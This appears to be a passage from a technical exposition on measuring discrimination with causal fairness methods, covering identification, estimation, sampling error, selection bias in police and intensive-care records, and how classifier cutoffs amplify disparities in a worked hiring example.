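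For the paths that do have a witness, one response is to estimate a different effect. Iván Díaz proposed in 2023 to replace one of the two conflicting values with a random draw from its distribution, known as a recanting twin. In the example, the applicant's postcode responds to her own degree, first as a member of a0 and then as a member of a1, but the recruiters see a degree drawn at random from people in a0. The effect then no longer depends on how one person's degrees under a0 and a1 are related. Favored postcodes become 12 percentage points more common, and a favored postcode adds 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32 to the chance of a job on average, so the twin effect is about +0.038.

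This number is identifiable, but it measures something different from the original effect. In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) prove that the two effects are equal in a linear outcome model if the witness and the later mediator do not interact. The signs also agree if the path works in the same direction for everyone, as it does in the hiring example when one hidden factor governs education. Otherwise the twin effect can be misleading. In simulations covering 320 settings in which the path helped some people and hurt others, the signs disagreed in 5 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the scenario. The rankings of the model's four paths differed even more often.

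Disagreement became more common as the correlation between the witness's two values became more negative, and this correlation cannot be estimated from data. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues derive bounds on the difference that an employer can compute. The twin effect must be zero if the path affects nobody, but it can also be zero for other reasons, so a zero does not prove that the path affects nobody. In a discrimination case, a twin effect is probably best used as a first indication that a path deserves attention, not as a measure of how much harm the path did.

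### Conditioning on facts about a person

An applicant who sues the employer will ask about her own case, not about the average member of group a0. The answer fits her case more closely as the analyst takes more facts into account, but including some facts makes it impossible to compute.

Region and group cause no problem because they come before the intervention, but education does because the intervention can change it. Suppose we know that an a0 applicant has no degree and want to know her chance of being hired if she were a member of a1. That chance depends on whether she would then have had a degree. The same hidden factor U_W affects both her actual education W and her counterfactual education W_a1. In the graph, A and U_W have arrows to W, while U_W and the value a1 have arrows to W_a1. The four arrows form the letter W, so Wu and colleagues call this the w graph.

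The files show W for some people and W_a1 for others, but never both for one person. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that P(Y_a1 = 1 | a0, w) is therefore not identifiable when group membership affects the outcome through W, even if the analyst knows the complete graph. Counterfactual fairness conditions on facts such as a0 and w. Because the probability is not identifiable, the effect for an applicant with a degree could be +0.10 or −0.10 in the previous section without any change in the records.

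Their theorem also lists the direct effect as unidentifiable, but it can be identified for members of a0. An a0 applicant's recorded education, w, is already W_a0, so the nested outcome reduces to Y_{a1,w}. If there is no hidden confounding, we can read the probability of that outcome from the table row with her region and education. The direct effect is 0.10 in every row, so an a0 applicant can cite it whatever her education.

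Measures that condition on the outcome are even harder to identify. The probability that a rejected applicant from a0 would have got the job as a member of a1 involves both of her potential outcomes. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies such joint probabilities as assumptions because no trial can measure them. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that nobody would lose the job by moving from a0 to a1.

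The answer is easy to compute because the hiring equations satisfy monotonicity. Treating everyone in a0 as a member of a1 from the start would raise their hiring rate from 0.242 to 0.422. Under monotonicity nobody would lose a job from this change, so the increase of 0.18 is the share of a0 applicants who were rejected but would have been hired. They make up 0.18/0.758, or about 24 percent, of the rejected a0 applicants. Without monotonicity, some applicants might gain while others lost, so this percentage could be larger and the analyst would have to report a range.

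### What each measure needs

The table below assumes an acyclic graph with the variables in the right groups. "Overlap" states where both groups must be present.

| Measure | Hidden common causes it tolerates | Overlap | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, as a description | any | both groups in the data | nothing |
| Risk difference, as the total effect | of W and Y | both groups in the data | no cause of A and no association with Z |
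| Total effect, adjusted for Z | of A and Z; of W and Y | in every region | a complete record of Z |
| Spurious effect | of A and Z; of W and Y | in every region | a complete record of Z |
| Direct and indirect effects | of A and Z | at every combination of region and degree | cross-world independence, or for the direct effect an experiment that alters the signal of group membership |
| Path-specific effect | of A and Z | at every combination of Z and the mediators | cross-world independence, the order of the mediators and no recanting witness |
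| Direct effect for an a0 applicant with known education | of A and Z | at her region and education | nothing |
| Total effect for an applicant with known education, as in counterfactual fairness | of A and Z | at every combination of region and degree | an assumption about how W_a0 and W_a1 go together |
| Total effect for an applicant with a known outcome | of A and Z; of W and Y | in every region | an assumption about how Y_a0 and Y_a1 go together, such as monotonicity |

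## Measuring discrimination in a dataset: estimation, sampling error and selection

The identification formulas express a causal measure through population frequencies, such as the share of a1 graduates from region 0 who get the job. Employers don't know these frequencies and can only substitute the shares they find in their n files. Saying that a dataset "contains" discrimination of 0.18 therefore means that it gives an estimate of 0.18 for the process that produced the data. The estimate can be wrong because the n applicants happened to be unusual, which is less likely in a larger sample. It can also be wrong because some kinds of people never enter the files, and collecting more files in the same way doesn't correct this error.

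### Plug-in and weighted estimates

A plug-in estimate replaces every probability in a formula with the matching frequency in the data. Zhang and colleagues estimate the total effect this way:

DE_D = Σ P̂(Y = 1 | a1, x) P̂(x | a1) − Σ P̂(Y = 1 | a0, x) P̂(x | a0).

Here x runs over all combinations of the other attributes, and the hat marks a frequency in D. Each sum weights the hiring rate in each cell by the share of the group in that cell, which gives the group's overall hiring rate. For the employer's 2,000 files, DE_D is the observed gap of 0.216. The plug-in estimate that adjusts for region is 0.18.

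Plecko and Bareinboim estimate the direct, indirect and spurious effects by weighting the records. Let f(a, z, w) be the estimated hiring rate of people from group a with region z and degree w. Each record, whichever group it belongs to, gets three weights:

- r_0 = P̂(a0 | z, w) / P̂(a0)
- r_01 = [P̂(a1 | z, w) / P̂(a1 | z)] × [P̂(a0 | z) / P̂(a0)]
- r_1 = P̂(a1 | z, w) / P̂(a1)

The estimates are averages over all n records:

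- direct effect: the average of [f(a1, z, w) − f(a0, z, w)] × r_0
- indirect effect: the average of f(a1, z, w) × (r_01 − r_0)
- spurious effect: the average of f(a1, z, w) × (r_1 − r_01)

The weight r_0 counts a record more heavily if its region and degree are typical of a0, so the weighted file resembles a0. Likewise, r_1 makes the file resemble a1. The weight r_01 produces a mixture that exists nowhere in the files. Its first factor gives people the distribution of education that a1 has in their region, and its second factor gives them a0's distribution across regions.

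| Region, degree | Records | Weighted by r_0 | Weighted by r_01 | Weighted by r_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no | 620 | 840 | 600 | 400 |
| 0, yes | 380 | 360 | 600 | 400 |
| 1, no | 380 | 400 | 240 | 360 |
| 1, yes | 620 | 400 | 560 | 840 |
| Share hired at the rates for a1 | | 0.342 | 0.422 | 0.458 |

The file weighted by r_0 has a hiring share of 0.242 at the rates for a0. The direct effect is therefore 0.342 − 0.242 = 0.10, the indirect effect is 0.08 and the spurious effect is 0.036, as before.

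Plecko and Bareinboim call each record's term in the first average its sample influence. They show that it estimates the direct effect for people with that record's attributes, multiplied by the ratio of their share of a0 to their share of the whole population. For someone from region 0 without a degree, it is 0.10 × 1.35 = 0.135, and for a graduate from region 1 it is 0.065. An auditor can sort the records by sample influence to see whether a few applicants account for most of the effect.

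### Doubly robust estimation

The weighted estimates use hiring rates and group shares. With four cells, the analyst can calculate both by counting applicants. With dozens of attributes, the analyst has to fit one statistical model for the hiring rates and another for the group shares, and either may be wrong. A doubly robust estimator is accurate in large samples if at least one of the two models is right. The following steps use it to estimate how many a0 applicants the recruiters would hire if they treated them as members of a1.

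1. Predict the hiring probability of each a0 applicant with the model f(a1, z, w), and add up the predictions.
2. Turn to the a1 applicants, whose results under this treatment are on file, and compute the model's error for each, Y − f(a1, z, w). Multiply the error by P̂(a0 | z, w) / P̂(a1 | z, w), the number of a0 applicants whom this person represents. Add the sum of these products to the first total.

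Suppose an analyst leaves the degree out of the hiring model, so that f is 0.35 for everyone in region 0 and 0.53 for everyone in region 1. The first step predicts 422 hires among the 1,000 a0 applicants, and the direct effect would be 0.18. But the model predicts too many hires among a1 applicants without a degree and too few among those with one. People without a degree are more common in a0, so the weighted errors add up to −80. The corrected total is 342, which gives the right direct effect of 0.10.

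If the hiring model is right and the group shares are wrong, the errors average to zero in every cell, so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate can be far off. The method also cannot correct for an unrecorded confounder. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) applies estimators of this type to more than a million hospital records. These estimators are also approximately normally distributed in large samples, which makes confidence intervals easy to compute.

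### Sparse cells and coarse categories

In the Adult data as Zhang and colleagues prepared them, there are nine attributes besides sex and income. With two values each, they form 512 combinations, or 1,024 cells when each combination is split by sex. A sample of 500 people has fewer than one record for every two cells. This doesn't affect DE_D, because a combination without women gets no weight in the women's hiring rate. But the direct effect compares men and women with the same combination, and many combinations contain only one sex or nobody.

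A common remedy is smoothing. The software by Berarducci and colleagues adds one imaginary record for every possible value of a variable, so that no frequency is undefined. This sets the hiring rate in an empty cell to one half. If the files contained no a1 applicants from region 0 without a degree, their estimated hiring rate would be 50 percent, when the true rate is 15 percent. The estimated direct effect in that row would be about 0.45 instead of 0.10. If both groups are missing from a cell, both rates are set to one half and the estimated difference is zero.

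Nearly empty cells cause a milder version of the problem. With the employer's 2,000 files, the 95 percent margin of error for the direct effect is about 0.037. If only 10 a1 applicants from region 0 lacked a degree, instead of 200, the margin would grow to about 0.10, because those 10 people would have to represent 420 members of a0. To check for this problem, Plečko and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 1 to 5 percent of patients whose attributes were most unusual for one of the two groups, and the results hardly changed.

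Merging categories, as Zhang and colleagues did because their data were too sparse, puts more people in each cell but hides differences within the merged categories. Suppose the employer's "degree" column combines bachelor's and master's degrees, and a master's adds a further 0.2 to the chance of a job. If half of the a1 graduates have a master's, compared with a quarter of the a0 graduates, the gap among graduates grows by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The analysis would count this increase as part of the recruiters' preference for a1, although the effect runs through education.

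Reducing the outcome or the protected attribute to two categories can be just as misleading. When Berarducci and colleagues split weekly working hours at a cutoff, the effect of sex depended heavily on the cutoff and was most pronounced around 40 hours. They also sorted five racial categories in the Adult data into a protected and an unprotected set. The total effects for the six pairs across the two sets ranged from −0.126 to 0.095, but their average was 0.006, which on its own would suggest that race made almost no difference to income.

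### How far chance can move the estimate

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error of DE_D. If the data contain n⁺ members of a1 and n⁻ members of a0, n in all, then

P(|DE_M − DE_D| ≤ t) > 1 − 4 exp(−n⁺n⁻t²/n).

The proof has four steps.

1. Each group's hiring rate is an average of independent decisions that equal 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any independent values between 0 and 1, says that the rate of a group with m members misses its true value by s or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2ms²).
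2. The error of a difference is at most the sum of the two errors. It stays within t if the rate for a1 is accurate to within s and the rate for a0 to within t − s.
3. Choose s = t√n⁻ / (√n⁺ + √n⁻). This demands more accuracy from the larger group and makes the two probabilities of failure equal, at 2 exp(−2n⁺n⁻t² / (√n⁺ + √n⁻)²).
4. Since (√n⁺ + √n⁻)² is never more than 2n, each probability is at most 2 exp(−n⁺n⁻t²/n). The probability that either rate fails is at most the sum, which gives the factor of 4.

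The theorem applies to the total effect only where that effect equals the risk difference, so for the employer it bounds the error in the observed gap of 0.216. With 5,000 applicants per group, n⁺n⁻/n is 2,500, and the bound reaches 95 percent at t = 0.042, whereas the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.018. With 1,000 per group and t = 0.05, the lower bound on the probability is 1 − 4 exp(−1.25), or about −0.15. A negative lower bound is uninformative, although by the normal approximation the estimate has a 98 percent chance of being within 0.05 of the population value.

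Much of this weakness comes from the proof, which treats the two rates separately and allows for both errors being large and in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference itself, instead gives the bound 1 − 2 exp(−2n⁺n⁻t²/n) under the same assumptions.

| Applicants per group | 95% margin, bound of Zhang and colleagues | 95% margin, inequality applied to the difference | 95% margin, normal approximation |
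|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| 5,000 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.018 |

An employer with thousands of files can use the normal approximation. The bounds hold for any sample size and any hiring rate, so they are useful when a group is very small or its hiring rate is close to zero. If a company has rejected all ten of its a0 applicants, the normal approximation wrongly puts the uncertainty in their hiring rate at zero.

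The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. An employer with 10,000 files, 500 of them from group a0, gets a margin of 0.096 from the bound of Zhang and colleagues, slightly wider than the margin for 2,000 files divided equally between the groups. All these margins assume that the decisions are independent, so a classifier trained on the same files needs a wider bound.

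### When the files leave people out

So far D has been a random draw from the population M, as Zhang and colleagues assume. Real records usually exist because of an event, such as an application, a police stop or a hospital admission. If group membership influences whether that event happens, the records can misrepresent the process no matter how many there are.

Suppose the employer keeps files only on applicants with a degree. It then has 380 files from a0, with 191 hires, and 620 from a1, with 383 hires. The gap in hiring rates falls from 0.216 to 0.618 − 0.503 = 0.115.

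| Measure | All applicants | Graduates only |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 0.216 | 0.115 |
| Gap after adjustment for region | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Indirect effect through the degree | 0.08 | 0 |
| Spurious effect | 0.036 | 0.015 |

Everyone in the remaining files has a degree, so education cannot explain any difference between them, and the indirect effect no longer appears in the data. The direct effect among graduates can still be estimated. It equals the direct effect for all applicants only because these recruiters favor a1 applicants equally strongly whether or not they have a degree, which nobody could learn from the graduates' files. The total effect of 0.18 can no longer be estimated from the files alone. Public statistics could supply the share of each group that has a degree, but the employer would still need to know how often it hires people without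 one. If the job required a degree, that rate would be zero, and the missing information would be easy to supply.

Selection biases even the estimate of the direct effect if a hidden factor influences both who enters the files and who gets the job. Applicants with U_W below 0.3 get a degree in either group and either region. Suppose these applicants also do better at interviews, which adds 0.3 to their chance of being hired. In region 0, all a0 graduates have a U_W below 0.3, but only 60 percent of a1 graduates do, because a1 members can get a degree with a U_W of up to 0.5. Recruiters would hire 75 percent of the a0 graduates and 73 percent of the a1 graduates. They would therefore appear in the files to slightly prefer a0, even though they still add 0.10 for membership in a1.

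The employer has files on graduates alone, so it can compute neither the total effect nor the direct effect. If it had files on all applicants, it could at least compute the total effect, but the hidden factor would still distort its estimate of the direct effect.

### Counterfactuals for a selected population

In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show that selection also undermines the models people use to achieve counterfactual fairness. Almost all of these models assume that the hidden factors are independent and that nothing causes the protected attribute. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that if members of a0 had belonged to a1, they would on average look just like the actual members of a1, as in a randomized trial.

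Ignorability is roughly plausible for sex at birth in a whole country. Fawkes and colleagues doubt it for the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used, which cover only people who attended law school. For these data, ignorability would mean that if the men had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the admission test, with the same grades as the women who did. In the 1950s, for example, most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female.

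Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model with independent hidden factors can give the correct counterfactuals for a selected sample if and only if ignorability holds within that sample. For it to hold, a change of group must multiply everyone's chance of entering the data by the same factor, whatever their attributes. The law school application process would not ensure this, and they argue that it is unlikely to happen by accident.

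Assuming ignorability can be unfair to the people the method is meant to protect. In the paper's example, a disability halves the hours an applicant can study, but she still earns grades good enough for law school. Without the disability she would presumably have been outstanding, but the model assumes that she would have resembled the average applicant without a disability. The a0 graduates from region 0 are in the same position. If recruiters had treated them as members of a1, they would have hired 85 percent of them, but a model that assumes ignorability predicts 73 percent, the rate for actual a1 graduates.

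Some effects remain identifiable under selection. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) gives a procedure that starts from the kind of graph that the FCI algorithm produces, which can also represent selection. The procedure returns a formula for the effect if the same formula is valid for every causal structure that the graph permits, and otherwise reports failure. Chen and Mooij prove that it finds such a formula whenever one exists. For the invented employer, whose data alone leave every arrow undecided, the procedure would have to report failure unless the analyst added background knowledge.

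When the procedure succeeds, its result describes people who would be selected under the intervention. If everyone belonged to a1, 60 percent of applicants would have a degree, and if everyone belonged to a0, 40 percent would. The hiring rates of these two sets of graduates differ by 0.096. This difference is a well-defined causal quantity, but the two sets contain partly different people, so it doesn't show whether recruiters treat a given graduate worse or how much group membership lowers an applicant's overall chance of being hired.

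### Police records of people who were stopped

Police departments record whom their officers stop, but not whom they see and let pass. Many studies of police violence compare how often officers use force against stopped people of different races. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that this comparison underestimates discrimination if officers also discriminate in deciding whom to stop.

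Knox and colleagues divide encounters into types according to what the officer would do. In some, such as an assault in progress, an officer stops the person regardless of race. In others, an officer stops a minority civilian but would let a white one pass. They assume the reverse never happens. Stopped white civilians then all come from serious encounters, while stopped minority civilians come from both serious and minor ones. Officers use less force in minor encounters, so including them lowers the rate of force among stopped minority civilians and makes the police look fairer.

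The correction for stopped minority civilians follows from one observation. If an officer would not have stopped a white person in the same situation, he would not have used force on that person either. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that happened only because of race. Then, for stopped minority civilians,

true effect = observed difference in force + ρ × rate of force against stopped white civilians.

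Suppose the rates are 22 percent for minority civilians and 20 percent for white civilians. The observed difference is then 2 percentage points, but if ρ is 0.32, the true effect is 2 + 0.32 × 20 = 8.4 points. Adding control variables to a regression does not remove this error, even if they capture every circumstance that differs between the races.

Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million stops by the New York Police Department between 2003 and 2013, which Roland Fryer had analyzed earlier. The records contain almost no information about ρ, so the researchers took it from other research. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007) implies that differences in earlier arrest rates cannot explain 32 percent of the stops of Black civilians. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) reports that police found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8 percent of stops of white civilians but only 2.5 percent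 of comparable stops of Black civilians, which implies a ρ of at least 0.34.

| New York stops, 2003–2013 | Usual method | Corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that was due to race | 10% | 39% |
| Black and Hispanic civilians handcuffed because of race | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 encounters if the civilian is Black | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |

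The article's table of bounds gives a somewhat higher figure for the last row, and a later *Corrigendum* addresses the values of ρ on which that table is based.

The direction of the error is more certain than its size. The corrected figures depend on ρ and on the assumption that the recorded circumstances, such as precinct and time of day, account for every relevant difference between encounters with white and minority civilians. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption without data on people whom officers did not stop. But Fryer's analysis depends on the same assumption, and also on ρ being zero.

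One could try to avoid the problem by asking only whether officers would have used less force on a white person they had been made to stop. Estimating this effect requires assuming that the serious and the minor encounters involve equal rates of force after adjusting for the recorded circumstances. That is hard to believe, because an officer's sense of danger influences both whether he stops someone and whether he uses force.

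Better data would help more than better formulas. To estimate the effect of race on force across all encounters, under the same assumptions, an analyst needs only two more numbers: how many white and how many minority civilians the officers encountered in comparable circumstances. Knox and colleagues propose getting them from highway speed cameras, which photograph every passing car. Researchers could match the license plates to police records to see which drivers officers stopped, searched or ticketed, and which they let pass.

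### Who reaches intensive care

Plečko and colleagues decomposed racial differences in deaths among intensive-care patients in Australia and the United States. The Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, including 38,736 Indigenous patients. The American data cover 38,844 white and African-American patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The confounders are age, sex and, in Australia only, neighborhood wealth. The mediators are chronic illness, reason for admission and severity of illness.

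The outcome is death in hospital, so a positive number in the table means that the majority group does worse.

| Majority minus minority, in percentage points | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference in death rates | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spurious effect | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect effect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct effect | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The observed differences in death rate have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three effects has the same sign in both. Minority patients are younger, on average by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in the United States, which lowers their death rate. They arrive in worse health and more often as emergencies, which raises it. The direct effect is puzzling because, among patients with the same recorded attributes, minority patients are more likely to survive.

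Plečko and colleagues suspect that selection explains the higher survival rate of minority patients, although better treatment could also explain it. Minority patients with poor access to a family doctor may end up in intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment would have prevented. These cases are less severe, so more of the patients survive. Majority patients get that earlier treatment, so only their more serious cases reach intensive care.

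Several findings support this. The direct effect appears among medical patients but not surgical patients, which also counts against a biological explanation. After adjustment for age, Indigenous Australians were 182 percent more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79 percent more likely for emergency surgery, but 14 percent less likely for planned surgery. Across twelve combinations of age group and admission type, the survival advantage tended to be larger where Indigenous people were admitted more often (correlation 0.45). Minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care, which would be unexpected if they were receiving better treatment.

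This makes selection plausible but doesn't prove it. A correlation of 0.45 across twelve groups is modest, and Plečko and colleagues had no data on how common each disease was, so some of the extra admissions may be due to more illness. The explanation also works only if the hospitals' severity scores don't capture all of the difference in severity, since the direct effect already compares patients with equal scores. The lack of data on income in Boston is less of a concern because poverty usually raises the risk of death, so accounting for it would probably make the minority's apparent advantage larger.

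Plečko and colleagues conclude that the sign of an effect does not show whether a group is disadvantaged. A group can have a lower death rate per admission but more deaths per head if it needs intensive care much more often. They therefore mapped, for each area of Australia, how much more likely Indigenous people are to enter intensive care than other residents of the same age. In parts of the northern outback, Indigenous people are up to ten times as likely.

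## Measuring discrimination in predictions

When a classifier replaces the recruiters, only the equation for the outcome changes, which turns the causal model M into the prediction model M_h:

- recruiters: Y ← f_Y(A, Z, W, U_Y)
- classifier: Ŷ ← h(A, Z, W)

Every causal measure defined for Y also applies to Ŷ, so an analyst can compute the same effects for the recruiters and the classifier and compare them.

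### What a known equation makes easier

The direct effect is easy to measure in a classifier's predictions because the employer can run h on any file, whereas nobody can write down exactly how recruiters decide. For a member of a0, the nested outcome is h(a1, z, w), the classifier's output after the employer changes the group entry in her file to a1. Averaging h(a1, z, w) − h(a0, z, w) over the a0 files gives the direct effect for that group. This works even where no a1 applicant has the same region and degree, because the employer can also run h on hypothetical files.

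Two assumptions that were hard to defend for recruiters' decisions also become unnecessary. The group, region and degree fully determine the prediction of the classifier h, so cross-world independence holds automatically. It also doesn't matter whether family connections affect both degrees and recruiters' decisions, because h uses only what is in the file.

The effect of group membership on the inputs is as hard to establish as before. For the indirect effect we need to know how often h would hire a0 applicants if they had belonged to a1 all along:

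P(Ŷ_a1 = 1 | a0) = Σ_{z,w} h(a1, z, w) P(w | a1, z) P(z | a0).

The middle factor is a frequency from the files. It describes the education a0 applicants would have had in the other group only if no hidden factor affects both group and education within a region, and running the classifier more often can't show whether one does.

A classifier may also use inputs that the human decision never used, which creates paths that M does not contain. Suppose the files include postcodes, which recruiters ignored. As long as h receives the group, region and degree, postcodes add no information about the recruiters' decisions. If the employer deletes the group entry, postcodes become useful because they indicate the group. If they identified the group with certainty, a retrained classifier would make exactly the same decisions as h. Its direct effect would be zero because it doesn't receive the group,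 and the whole difference in treatment would run along the new path A → postcode → Ŷ.

### The hiring example

The classifier h hires applicants whose hiring probability is at least one half, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. It therefore hires everyone with a degree who belongs to a1, comes from region 1, or both. It hires 620 of the 1,000 applicants from a1 and 200 of the 1,000 from a0, so the gap in hiring rates is 0.42, compared with 0.216 under the recruiters.

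To decompose the gap, we start with the 200 hires among the 1,000 applicants in a0. If we change the group entry in their files to a1, h hires all 380 who have a degree. If they also had the education they would have had as members of a1, half of the 600 from region 0 and 70 percent of the 400 from region 1 would have a degree, so h would hire 580. The remaining 40 hires in the gap reflect the larger share of a1 that comes from region 1.

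| | Recruiters | h | Classifier trained without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Spurious effect | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gap | 0.216 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The classifier in the last column receives only region and degree. Recruiters hired 50.3 percent of the graduates from region 0 and 61.8 percent of those from region 1, so this classifier hires everyone with a degree and nobody else. The group has no direct effect on its decisions, but its gap is larger than the recruiters'. Leaving out the group reduces accuracy only slightly. h disagrees with the recruiters in 534 of the 2,000 cases, and the classifier without A disagrees with them in 552.

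The average total effect also grows, from 0.18 to 0.35, and the effect now differs between the regions. Belonging to a1 instead of a0 raises the hiring rate from 0 to 50 percent for people from region 0, and from 50 to 70 percent for people from region 1.

These results are fragile because several shares are close to the cutoff of one half. In a random sample of 2,000 files, at least one of the three critical shares (45, 55 and 55 percent) would cross the cutoff by chance about one time in five. The gap could then be 0.22, 0.24 or 0.62, depending on which share crossed. This may help explain why the support vector machines that Zhang and colleagues trained on samples of 10,000 records differed so much in their effects. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) also observes that the random numbers used in training have little influence on accuracy but appear to have more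 on fairness. An employer that audits one version of its classifier can't assume that the next version will behave the same way.

### What the cutoff adds

The gap nearly doubles because h turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Plecko and Bareinboim developed a way to measure the effect of this step. They start with the company that hired 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men. An accurate score would give every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51, a difference of 2 percentage points. A cutoff at one half would then reject every woman and accept every man, adding 98 points to the difference.

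They call the change that the cutoff makes for each person the margin complement:

M(u) = 1[S(u) ≥ t] − S(u),

where S is the score, t is the cutoff, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (This M is a number for each person, not the causal model.) In the company, it is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for a man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for a woman.

Since the prediction is the sum of the score and the margin complement, each of its effects is also a sum of two parts. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that under the standard fairness model the first part is inherited from the human decisions. The best possible score is S(a, z, w) = P(Y = 1 | a, z, w), and the identification formulas for the effects on Y use exactly these probabilities. Putting S in place of Y therefore leaves the results unchanged. For the employer:

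| | Inherited from the recruiters | Added by the cutoff | Total for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Indirect effect | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Spurious effect | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Gap | 0.216 | 0.204 | 0.42 |

Most of the discrimination that the cutoff adds is along the path through education. With the recruiters, a degree raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 40 percentage points. With h, it raises that chance from 0 to 100% for anyone in a1.

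The theorem assumes no hidden confounding. Suppose the recruiters actually respond to family connections and never look at degrees, so that their direct effect is 0.18 and their indirect effect is zero. The files are the same, so the score is too, and it still uses degrees, with a direct effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.08. The classifier would have introduced a path through degrees that was absent from the recruiters' decisions, but the decomposition would attribute that path's effect of 0.08 to the recruiters.

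A cutoff can also reduce an effect. Plecko and Bareinboim extend their example with a PhD, which adds β to the chance of being hired. Being male adds α to that chance, and the share of people with a PhD is higher among men by λ. They conclude that the cutoff increases the gap from α + λβ to α/β + λ. This is right for a qualification measured on a continuous scale, but not for the yes-or-no PhD they describe. With α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, every PhD holder has a score of at least 0.6 and everyone else at most 0.2. The classifier therefore selects only the PhD holders, and the gap stays at 0.20, whereas their formula would give 0.40. The direct effect falls from 0.10 to zero, and the effect through the PhD rises from 0.10 to 0.20.

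Moving the cutoff sometimes helps. Wang and Russakovsky examined a program that labeled people in photographs as men or women. It labeled 75.6 percent as men, although 71.2 percent were men. When they moved the cutoff so that the two shares matched, a standard non-causal measure of bias amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The same adjustment would not help the employer. The recruiters hired 700 people and h hires 820. If the employer hired the 700 applicants with the highest scores and broke ties at random, it would hire 560 from a1 and 140 from a0, and the gap would still be 0.42.

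### Weak and strong business necessity

Suppose the employer can justify its interest in degrees. Does this justify an indirect effect of 0.08, which the recruiters already produced, or the 0.20 that h produces? The existing legal idea of business necessity doesn't distinguish between the two, so Plecko and Bareinboim propose three rules for each path:

- If the path is not justified, the score and the cutoff must both contribute nothing.
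- Under weak business necessity, the score may have the same effect along the path as the human decisions had, but the cutoff may add nothing.
- Under strong business necessity, the score must again match the human decisions, and the cutoff may add any amount.

The weak version would limit the employer to an effect of 0.08 along the path through education, and the strong version would allow 0.20. Neither would allow the direct effect of 0.18.

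The weak version seems closer to the reason for the exception. The employer can argue that graduates do the job better, but it is harder to argue that the job requires turning a 40-point difference in hiring chances into an absolute rule. The weak version is difficult to satisfy, however. With only group, region and degree on file, no rule that treats identical files identically can reproduce both the indirect effect of 0.08 and the spurious effect of 0.036. The employer could draw lots, hiring each applicant with a probability equal to their score. The gap would then be 0.216 on average, and the employer could remove the direct effect by changing the scores. But even before that change, decisions by lot would disagree with the recruiters in about 34 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for h. Rejected applicants might not accept a lottery either. More detailed files would help, because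 scores would be more spread out and fewer applicants would cross the cutoff together.

Both versions also use the human decisions as the standard. A score that relies less on degrees than the recruiters did would violate both versions, even if the recruiters overrated degrees.

### Intensive care

Plecko and Bareinboim also applied their method to patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The outcome is dying in hospital or staying in intensive care for more than ten days. Suppose the hospital wants to keep the half of its patients at highest risk of this outcome in its most acute unit. The cutoff is then the median score, so it depends on the number of places in the unit, not on whether a patient's risk exceeds one half. Race is the protected attribute. The confounders are sex, age and chronic illness, and the mediators are the admission diagnosis and several measures of severity.

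Along the direct path, African-American patients are less likely to be assigned to the acute unit. Part of this difference comes from the outcome and part from the cutoff, which has a large effect for only a few patients. The result is consistent with the higher survival rate that Plečko and colleagues found among minority patients. If selection explains that rate, as they suspected, a hospital using the scores would monitor these patients less because of how they came to be admitted.

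Plecko and Bareinboim report negative values for the other two effects and conclude that minority patients get more acute care through these paths. By their definitions, a negative value means the opposite. They read negative values correctly in their analysis of salaries, where they conclude that the mediators favor men. Either the signs or the interpretation must be wrong in the hospital example, so only its direct effect can be accepted as reported.

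### Leaving out the protected attribute

The employer reduced its gap from 0.42 to 0.24 by leaving out the group entry, but leaving it out doesn't always reduce the gap. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, study when a classifier introduces a disparity that is absent from its training data. They define introduced total variation as the size of the gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the data. For h, it is 0.42 − 0.216 = 0.204.

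In one example, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Men and women are equally talented and pass the final test equally often in the data. The model's only input is the result of an earlier test, which all talented men but only 90 percent of talented women pass. The best prediction is a 90.5 percent chance of passing the final test for those who passed the earlier one, and about 10 percent for those who failed it. Women fail the earlier test more often, so their average prediction is 4 percentage points lower than men's, even though nobody discriminated in the final test.

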